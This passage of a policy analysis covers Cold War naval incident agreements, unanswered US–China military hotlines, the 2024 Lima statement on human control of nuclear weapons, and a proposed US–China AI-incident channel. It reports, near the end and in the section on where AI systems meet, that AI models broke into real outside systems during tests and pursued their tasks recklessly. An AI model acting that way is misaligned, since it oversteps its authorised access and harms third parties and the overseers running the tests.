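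Keeping complaints private also helped, because an admiral could then correct a captain without appearing to give in to a foreign power. In 1967, Ford, Gorshkov and Radio Moscow made public accusations within days of the *Walker* collisions. In 1980, by contrast, the American navy took its first complaints to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington.

Both navies also stood to lose from dangerous encounters, since a collision damages both ships and, by the early 1970s, Soviet intelligence ships were as exposed to harassment as American ones. Crews could watch and photograph each other, so the facts of an incident were usually available. The agreement does not limit the number of ships, their weapons or where they sail on the high seas, so neither side had to give anything up, and either would have gained little by violating it.

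Twelve NATO countries eventually signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian officers still held their yearly review in July 2018, as the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. The accord was still in place in December 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

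### Submarines, distances and the Black Sea

The United States insisted on leaving submerged submarines out of the agreement, presumably because a submarine that announces its position loses most of its military value. Article III requires surface ships to show a warning signal when they exercise with submarines, but the agreement has no rules for submarines' encounters under water.

The navies never agreed on fixed distances. If they had set a minimum of 500 yards, all fourteen of the *Besslednyi*'s approaches would have been clear breaches. Under the existing wording, a captain can come within 100 yards and still claim he never risked a collision. The vaguer rule gives reviewing officers more to argue about, but a safe distance depends on speed and weather, and a fixed minimum could encourage captains to go right up to it.

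On 12 February 1988 two Soviet vessels struck the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* in the Black Sea. The damage was light, but American navy officials said at a briefing that the contact was unquestionably deliberate (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Moscow protested that the Americans had entered its territorial waters. Pentagon officials acknowledged that the ships were inside the 12-mile zone the Soviet Union claimed, according to *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter* in the Los Angeles Times. The officials cited the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial waters if they do nothing threatening.

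The two governments disagreed about what that right covered, and rules written for the high seas could not settle the question. Better signals would not have helped, because each side knew where the other's ships were and what they were doing, and the Soviet captains apparently meant to make physical contact.

Redden and Saunders find the same problem in Chinese harassment of American surveillance ships. They argue that existing rules were clear enough to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, but that China sometimes broke them deliberately to make surveillance riskier. The United States and China added further rules for sea and air encounters in 2014. Such rules work best when neither side wants an accident, and less well when one side finds the risk of one useful.

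The agreements also have gaps in coverage. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey was one of the twelve NATO countries with an incidents-at-sea agreement, but those agreements apply only at sea, outside territorial waters. *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Kulesa, Frear and Raynova, 2016) refers to more than 60 dangerous incidents involving Russia and Western countries in the year to March 2015. By contrast, *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) calls the recent Russian passes near American ships and planes "rare hiccups" in a 44-year accord. Both accounts can be right, since the 60 incidents include airspace violations and an abduction on land, while Winkler was writing only about the American agreement.

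The agreement's definition of aircraft is also out of date because it covers only crewed ones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

### Where AI systems meet

When the *Besslednyi* came within fifty feet of the *Walker*, both crews could see the danger and had reason to turn away. Frontier labs, by contrast, train their models inside their own buildings, where a rival's engineers can neither watch nor signal to them. If a lab doubles the size of a training run and the run goes well, a rival may feel less safe, but there is no collision or shared damage. A rule against such runs would be a restraint agreement, and the 1972 negotiators avoided limits of that kind.

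The chain of command is also different for AI. An admiral can order every captain in the fleet to keep clear, but frontier labs are companies, and many of their users are beyond any government's control. Pedrozo raises a similar problem at sea, where most Chinese interference with American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not have covered.

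The analogy works better for systems that leave their owner's premises. Autonomous ships and aircraft are the closest match, since they will meet a rival's forces in the waters and skies the 1972 agreement covers. Extending its definition of aircraft to drones would be simple, but deciding who must obey the rules is harder, because Article II relies on instructions to commanding officers and an autonomous vessel may have none on board. The people who write its software decide in advance how it responds to a warning signal. The yearly review could therefore become more effective, as a navy that accepted a complaint could correct every vessel with one software update, although a programming fault could also spread through a whole fleet this way.

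AI systems that break into foreign computer networks fit the agreement's model less well. Warships fly flags, but these systems are built to hide their presence and origin, as submerged submarines are. No government is likely to promise that its spying software will identify itself.

Accidental intrusions are a more promising subject. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might accidentally enter a foreign company's network during a test. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems in this way. Neither government gains if the victim mistakes the accident for an attack. Labs could give notice of risky tests, as navies do before dangerous exercises, and name an official to take complaints, like a naval attaché. They could also add an identifying mark to the agent's traffic. The mark would need a secret code that the lab could confirm afterwards,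 because a real attacker might otherwise copy the mark and pass off a break-in as a test gone wrong.

State A could not use these rules to find out whether a lab in state B had really automated AI research, but the rules could spare A a second alarm, such as an unexplained intrusion in the week the newspaper published its report.

### Proposals for an autonomous-systems version

Researchers began to develop the idea before AI agents were widely used. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) argued that Cold War confidence-building measures could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. A few months later, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in a report published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). The agreement, deliberately named to recall the 1972 accord, would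 cover military systems that act without direct human control.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a modest grant of $100,000 to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. It also describes a workshop with people from AI companies, governments and militaries. One participant believed the group had spent more working hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than everyone combined had spent on them before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then applied the approach to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where militaries are adopting them with little experience of how they behave near a rival's forces.

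Horowitz returns to the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describing a forum in which states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building it on the existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. This version is closer to the 1972 agreement's attaché contacts and yearly reviews than to its rules of manoeuvre. It may be easier to negotiate because a state can attend a meeting without revealing how its drones decide when to fire. But Soviet and American officers could judge each complaint against the text of their agreement. Without agreed rules, a state might learn through the forum that a rival's drone had behaved unexpectedly, but it could not establish whether the rival had broken a promise.

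Another reason for caution is that scenario exercises indicate confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, according to War on the Rocks. The exercises also suggested that uncrewed systems could be stabilising in such a crisis. This may be because a government can lose a drone without having to answer for dead sailors. However, an exercise cannot reproduce years of contact between the same officers, and the American and Soviet navies had been meeting for seven years when the *Harlan County* complaints reached Moscow.

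## Why have US–China crisis lines gone unanswered?

The United States and China have a hotline between their leaders, a telephone link between their defence ministries, regular talks on safety at sea, and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Formally, these cover most of what Washington and Moscow set up from 1963 to 1972. In several crises, though, American officials have called Beijing and reached nobody who could talk to them.

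### The lines and who answers them

The two governments agreed on the leaders' link in 1997 and opened it in 1998. China's Defense Ministry resisted a line of its own for years before agreeing to one in 2007. That November, US defense secretary Robert Gates and his Chinese counterpart, Cao Gangchuan, announced the Defense Telephone Link, which opened in April 2008.

The 2008 link is a hotline only in a loose sense. According to The Independent, one government sends the other a request for a call or video conference between senior officials, who then talk over encrypted lines. The other government has 48 hours or more to respond, though it can answer immediately. China's first response may only be a question, such as how senior an official the Americans expect to speak to, according to Geographical. An American request reportedly goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the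 Communist Party's leadership compound, and that office decides whether to pass it to the Defence Ministry or to military headquarters.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up regular meetings on safety at sea, similar to the yearly reviews between the American and Soviet navies. In November 2014 the two defence ministries added a memorandum on encounters at sea, which they extended to encounters in the air in 2015. The memorandum draws on the international collision rules. Like the 1972 agreement, it discourages simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side, but unlike that agreement it is not legally binding. Captains and pilots apply the rules themselves, so an encounter can end safely without a call between the capitals.

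| Arrangement | Start | Who talks | How contact begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' link | 1998 | US president and Chinese Party leader | Staff on each side arrange a call |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Senior defence officials | One side sends a request and waits for a reply |
| Maritime consultation | 1998 | Officers and defence officials | Scheduled meetings |
| Encounter rules | 2014 (air rules 2015) | Captains and pilots | Radio and signals during the encounter |
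| Regional commanders' calls | 2024 | US Indo-Pacific Command and a Chinese theatre command | Staff on each side arrange a call |

### The collision of 2001 and the standoff of 2009

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. American officials tried repeatedly to reach China's leaders and got no response. One official quoted in Geographical, apparently describing this crisis, recalled more than 12 hours of silence. The official finally located a Chinese counterpart who was visiting Argentina, and persuaded the Argentines to take him a phone at a barbecue.

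The official said that call made it possible to defuse the crisis. If this was the Hainan crisis, the call did not resolve it alone. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the US ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission. American and Chinese diplomats had worked out the wording in Beijing. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, later said that on very difficult issues it was sometimes "hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

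The defence link was less than a year old when a similar incident tested it in March 2009. Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, remembered that the Americans called and the phone just rang. It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to speak, Fortune (2023) reports.

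David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But if the subject was sensitive, the staff promised to call back when their leaders were ready to talk, and then "Nothing would happen." Like the hourly tests on the Moscow hotline, the test calls confirmed that the equipment worked and someone was at the desk, but they could not show whether anyone would discuss a crisis.

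### From the 2022 suspension to the 2023 summit

Contact was shrinking well before China formally suspended it. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, described how high-level military contact declined as relations worsened. The two governments had also gone more than three years without a formal high-level strategic dialogue.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling the maritime consultation meetings, the two defence ministries' policy talks and planned calls between regional commanders. It announced these steps as countermeasures, so Washington knew why the talks had stopped. The two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, still met in Cambodia that November.

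On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States over several days. Austin called Wei shortly afterwards, but Wei did not take the call, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. A few days later the Chinese Defence Ministry said the United States had used force and so failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, but the defence ministers remained out of contact.

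That June China refused a meeting between Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, at a security conference in Singapore. Austin called the refusal unfortunate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*). The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and China objected to a meeting while the sanctions remained in place.

The suspension lasted fifteen months and ended only when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, at a summit in California on 15 November 2023, to resume military communication. Progress was then slow. The defence ministers did not speak until 16 April 2024 (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, did not speak with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command until September.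 Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* treats that call as a positive step after months of delay.

Two months later another Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin. The talks had broken down for the first time in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024).

### Who has the authority to answer?

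The simplest explanation is that the people who receive the calls may not have the authority to speak for China. The Communist Party controls the armed forces through its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. *Geographical* reports that even in an emergency, Chinese commanders are unlikely to talk to their American counterparts before the Politburo, the Party's leading body, tells them to.

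China's defence minister may not have much more freedom. The US defense secretary sits directly below the president in the chain of command, but the Jamestown Foundation notes that Dong Jun did not have a seat on the Central Military Commission. An American who called Dong would have reached a senior military diplomat who could pass on a message but probably could not order a ship to turn around.

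This explanation fits 2001 and 2009 well. The silences lasted from half a day to a day, about as long as a cautious bureaucracy might need to establish the facts and get instructions. It also matches Sedney's account of staff waiting for their leaders. It explains 2023 much less well. The Defence Ministry publicly defended its refusal within a week, so the leadership had clearly made up its mind by then.

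### Do safety lines protect American patrols?

Beijing may also avoid crisis lines because it thinks they could make patrols by American ships and aircraft close to China look legitimate, according to current and former US officials cited in Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying*. Chinese forces do not patrol the American coast in the same way. The officials also believe Beijing prefers to keep its intentions ambiguous. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that China's military "has never been interested in these channels" and sees openness as a disadvantage.

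Li Shangfu made the Chinese case publicly at the Singapore conference in 2023. He asked why such incidents happened near China rather than near other countries, and said foreign warships and aircraft should stay away to prevent them. The title *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) sums up the worry that safeguards may encourage risk-taking, as a seatbelt may make a driver feel safe enough to speed.

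The worry is coherent. Suppose a dependable hotline halves the chance that a collision turns into a wider clash, and the Pentagon responds by flying twice as many patrols. China would then face the same overall risk of a clash and twice as much surveillance. But I doubt that the Pentagon decides how much to patrol based on whether the hotline works, because it kept up its patrols through years when it could not count on anyone in Beijing to answer.

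China has also accepted other arrangements that make patrols safer. Its officers still attend the maritime consultations and review how both sides have applied the 2014 rules. They can regularly object to American operations at these meetings, which may make the consultations more attractive to China than a hotline. The patrol argument also cannot explain why China refused the call in February 2023, which concerned a Chinese balloon that had been flying over the United States.

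### Silence as pressure

China may also refuse contact because the United States wants it so much. A commentary in Asia Times (2023) argues that American eagerness gives Beijing leverage, since Washington might make a concession to get its calls answered, perhaps on a non-military issue, or might overlook an incident such as the balloon. It also argues that a line would probably achieve little, because Chinese crews who obstruct American ships are following orders from the top and already know that the United States objects. The Black Sea collisions of 1988 present the same difficulty, since they were apparently deliberate.

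The 2022 suspension is the strongest evidence for this view. China chose the date, gave Pelosi's visit as the reason and cancelled several kinds of talks at once. It is harder to say what China gained. Biden met Xi in California, but the summit suited both leaders, and American support for Taiwan continued.

Washington also breaks off contact. After the Hainan collision, the Pentagon restricted its dealings with the Chinese military and reviewed each proposed exchange separately. In February 2023, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, a day before the shootdown that led to the refused call. Washington also kept its sanctions on Li while asking him for a meeting. Chinese officials can reasonably say that both governments use access as a reward, though none of these US actions amounts to ignoring a call in an emergency.

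China does answer sometimes. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told the Senate that he had called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was coming. They spoke again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. In both calls Milley offered reassurance that the Chinese had good reason to want, and Li was willing to listen. The Jamestown Foundation lists other benefits that Beijing sees in hotlines, including safer handling of crises, a chance to signal its intentions and a reputation as a responsible power.

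Most accounts of unanswered calls come from American officials, some of whom were pressing China to restore contact at the time. Calls that go through smoothly rarely make the news. There is enough evidence of the failures to take them seriously, but nobody has published the full list of calls needed to calculate how often China answers.

The cases suggest that lack of authority delays a reply by hours or a day, while silences lasting weeks or months are political decisions. Giving a duty officer more freedom to speak could shorten a delay like the one in 2009, but it would not have made Wei take Austin's call.

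### The 2026 memorandum

After meeting Dong in November 2025, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to prevent and calm incidents. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

The presidents made the next attempt. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. When the visit ended, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries "as soon as possible", in the words of Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The same summit produced the agreement on an AI-incident channel.

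Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable, so that it would not rest only on the leaders' personal relationship. Events since 2022 support that concern, as military contact largely stopped over a dispute about Taiwan and resumed only when the presidents met.

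US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. They considered more channels and faster ways of getting in touch, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026), a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman described an in-depth exchange on avoiding misjudgement but did not mention a signing.

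Disagreements inside the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026). The negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but neither government appears to have announced a signing by late that month.

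The older maritime talks continued, with officers meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed the past year under the encounter rules and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and that emergency mechanisms could keep incidents from escalating. Because Global Times is state-run, the quotation at least shows that Chinese state media are willing to promote crisis communication when relations are good.

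### Messages and appointments

Johnson's message about the *Liberty* reached Kosygin over the Moscow hotline as text, so Kosygin did not have to agree to a conversation first. The 2008 arrangement for the Defense Telephone Link requires the Americans to request an appointment. The Chinese can decline or ignore the request before hearing what the Americans want to tell them.

A written link would therefore solve part of the problem. Austin could have sent Wei an explanation of the balloon shootdown within minutes, despite a refusal to talk. But the link would not have given Austin an answer. To learn what its rival is doing, a government needs a reply from someone who knows and is allowed to say.

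In *Beijing is unavailable to take your call* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, identifies two other weaknesses. The existing procedures are too slow to control an escalating crisis, and the links were not designed to survive a major war. Ruhl wants the two governments to agree on how they will use the lines, set up a faster dedicated channel, and protect the equipment against attack. Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) also proposes a line for AI incidents.

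In earlier research for Founders Pledge, Ruhl concluded that adding hotlines would probably achieve little, and recommended finding out why China does not answer calls. It seems right to do that first, since stronger cables and faster software mainly help when both governments want to talk, as Johnson and Kosygin did in 1967. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* treats a refusal to respond as a threat to crisis communication, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes, but engineers can do much less about a refusal than about the other two.

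Routine contact gives some protection against a breakdown in communication, but less than the American and Soviet navies' experience might suggest. Their yearly review continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the US–China maritime consultations were among the first things China cancelled in 2022. A yearly meeting is most likely to survive a dispute if both militaries value it for their own reasons and have promised to hold it.

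In the hypothetical case of states A and B, A has three days to decide whether to leave their agreement. If B took the 48 hours that the 2008 arrangement allows, A would have one day left to consider the answer. If B first asked what level of official A wanted to speak to, A might have to decide without an answer. An AI line could avoid this if the two governments chose in advance who would reply and gave that person standing permission to confirm or deny a short list of facts. They would have to agree on the list before a crisis, because during one the official would again be waiting for instructions.

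## What does the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear decisions commit the two states to?

Governments can agree on some wording before a crisis. Presidents Biden and Xi did this for nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments then announced that humans should keep control of the decision to use these weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that day that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

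After the two presidents met, each government published its own account of the meeting instead of signing a common text. The commitment is a single sentence that appears in both accounts.

### The wording

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts in English on 17 November. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), says the presidents "stressed" this need. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), says they "affirmed" it. The rest of the phrase is identical in all three accounts, so the change of verb probably means little.

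The accounts differ more in the text around the nuclear sentence than in the sentence itself. The first Chinese version leaves out the passages on AI risk and military AI, and the second includes them in nearly the same words as the American account.

| Subject | White House | China, 08:28 | China, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
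| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
| AI safety | "improve AI safety" | Absent | "make AI safer" |
| Military AI | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The statement affirms the need to maintain human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. Sullivan had told reporters that the American readout would present the point as an agreement, but the sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain that word. "Maintain" also assumes that humans already have control, so a state that has changed nothing since 2024 has fully complied.

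The sentence does not mention AI either, but readers know that it concerns AI because the White House put it between two sentences about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) mentions AI explicitly, in the phrase "human control, instead of AI". Taken literally, the official wording is broader and would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI.

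### How China came to agree

The idea came from the United States, Britain and France, which submitted a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, they undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 an American official urged China to match the US commitment, according to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore.

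That same month the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva. The talks apparently did not cover decisions on nuclear weapons, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue (talks between experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments) on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance*. It is unclear how much this dialogue contributed to the Lima statement.

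China still seemed unwilling in September. A summit on military AI in Seoul, attended by nearly 100 countries, adopted a non-binding document calling for "human control and involvement" in actions concerning nuclear use, but Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign it. In October the Biden administration wrote the principle into a national security memo for its own agencies. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms before the two presidents met.

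When a reporter asked what had changed since Seoul, Sullivan declined to speak for China and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at their California summit a year earlier. The narrower wording of the Lima sentence may partly explain the change. It covers only the nuclear decision itself, whereas the Seoul document, like the Western paper of 2022, also covered actions that inform the decision. China may also have preferred to settle the matter directly with the United States rather than join a document others had drafted.

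### What the sentence leaves out

A nuclear launch follows many steps. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and computers combine their data. Officers judge whether a warning is real, staff give the leader options and targets, the leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both states remain free to use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size, choose targets or recommend a response.

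AI is most likely to be introduced in these areas. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, quoted by Asia Times before the Lima meeting, said people handled both decisions and launch procedures, but there were discussions about letting AI automate parts of the process.

Neither government has published a definition of "human control". The term could mean that the president personally orders every launch, or only that an officer can cancel a launch that a machine has begun. Read broadly, it could even cover an automatic retaliation system that a leader switches on at the start of a crisis, since a human made that choice.

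China's position on conventional weapons is a reason to take this ambiguity seriously. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if, once in use, it has no human oversight "and cannot be terminated". China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would exempt nearly every weapon a military might want to build. There is no public evidence that China understands human control of nuclear weapons in the same way, but if it did, an off switch might be enough to count as human control.

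A president could make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the two leaders said a human should, while relying entirely on a machine's warning and recommendation. Suppose a warning system reports with 97% confidence that forty missiles will land in twelve minutes, and recommends immediate retaliation. The president's advisers are looking at the same screen and have no other information, and the president approves the launch.

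The 97% could also be badly wrong. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 nights, or about once in 27 years. False alarms would then be a hundred times as common as real ones, so about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. A real attack is more likely in a crisis, which changes the odds, but the president would still need an adviser who understood the odds or a second source of evidence.

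During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the satellite warning partly because it showed only five missiles and ground radar had not picked them up. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one score could hide that kind of disagreement between the two sources from the officer on duty. A human would still make the decision, but with less information.

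The two states also did not set up a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count launchers, but control over a launch depends on software and procedures that both militaries guard closely. A demonstration would be weak evidence of compliance, because operators could load different software the next day.

### Was it worth anything?

On the sceptical reading, the two states gave up nothing by making the statement, and no one can check whether they abide by it. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and the United States had already held the same policy for two years. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan acknowledged that he had received no assurance the next administration would carry the statement forward.

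Still, agreeing to the sentence seems to have been a diplomatic concession for China, though not a military one. China did not accept it in May, and CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed. Beijing may have feared that one sentence about nuclear weapons would lead to demands for arms control. It may also have held back something harmless to trade it later, which is one explanation for its handling of military hotlines. In neither case would China have been giving up a plan to automate launches.

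Supporters can defend the statement even if it changed no one's weapons in 2024. Sullivan argued that governments "need to start somewhere" and that a simple principle was a good place to begin. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything about nuclear weapons or AI. With the statement, four of the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises had endorsed human control, with Russia apparently the exception.

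A norm can also influence debate inside a government. Perhaps nobody wants to automate a launch decision today, but that could change if missiles get faster or a rival's AI looks threatening. An officer who then proposed automation would be asking the leader to go back on a public position, and colleagues who disagreed could quote the leader's own words. This effect is plausible in both countries but hard to observe from outside.

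The claim that Lima laid a foundation is easier to test, because we can check what followed. Little did at first. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. Stokes and Remler write that no further discussions had followed by May 2026. They recommended expert talks on what human control means in practice, which the Lima statement did not address. They also wanted the two governments to discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen if one country's autonomous vessel collides with another's.

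Stokes and Remler concede that China's poor record of keeping promises, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, calls for vigilance. The Lima statement is in one respect harder to police than that agreement, because a change inside another country's nuclear command system might leave no sign visible to outsiders, whereas a company that suffers a cyberattack can sometimes find traces of the intruder.

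### From Lima to Shenzhen

AI returned to the leaders' agenda in 2026, although the two governments often described the results differently. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the Chinese account of that visit, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

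The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced something that went well beyond Lima. He told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions generally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

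- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These rules allow different uses of AI. The first forbids a drone from picking out a supply truck and destroying it with no person approving the strike. The second probably allows this, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action. Under the third, a general could order a large offensive and then leave AI to choose every target in it, because a human was involved in launching it. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which both governments used in 2024.

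Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi's public remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, but they express a general wish to keep AI under human control, not a rule about military operations. Bessent may have accurately described a real understanding, but a television interview with an American official will not settle the matter if Chinese officials later remember the understanding differently. The Lima sentence covers far less, but both governments have published it on their websites.

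### In a sudden crisis

If a rumour spread during a military standoff over Taiwan that China had connected an AI system to its nuclear launch controls, Washington could ask Beijing whether it still stood by the Lima statement. Beijing could answer that question more easily than an accusation, because a Chinese official could repeat words that Xi has already approved, perhaps without waiting for the leadership to draft new ones. This might shorten the kind of delay that followed the 2001 and 2009 incidents.

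The Americans would learn less from the answer than they might hope, because China would say yes if the rumour were false and probably also if it were true. A refusal to answer would be worrying but ambiguous, since Beijing has declined American calls for political reasons before. The declaration also does not give a president more time to respond to an incoming missile, or oblige either government to answer a call.

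A declaration like Lima's would not settle State A's main question in the hypothetical case, which is whether a lab in State B has automated AI research, but it could make A less afraid of that possibility. Part of A's fear may be that B would put its new AI in charge of weapons. If A believed B's promise not to do so, being left behind might seem five times as bad as losing the restraint agreement, instead of ten times. A should then leave only if it puts the chance that the report is true above 1 in 6 (about 17%), instead of 1 in 11 (about 9%). If A put that chance at 12%, it would stay in the agreement, provided it had trusted B's promise before the newspaper story appeared.

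## What would the US–China channel for AI incidents cover?

The AI-incident channel deals with things AI systems have already done, whereas the Lima statement of 2024 concerned a step that neither government was known to be planning. China published a list of eight outcomes after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. In the seventh, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

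### The intrusions of 2026

Several AI accidents became public in the weeks before the governments' talks. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

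Other labs had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

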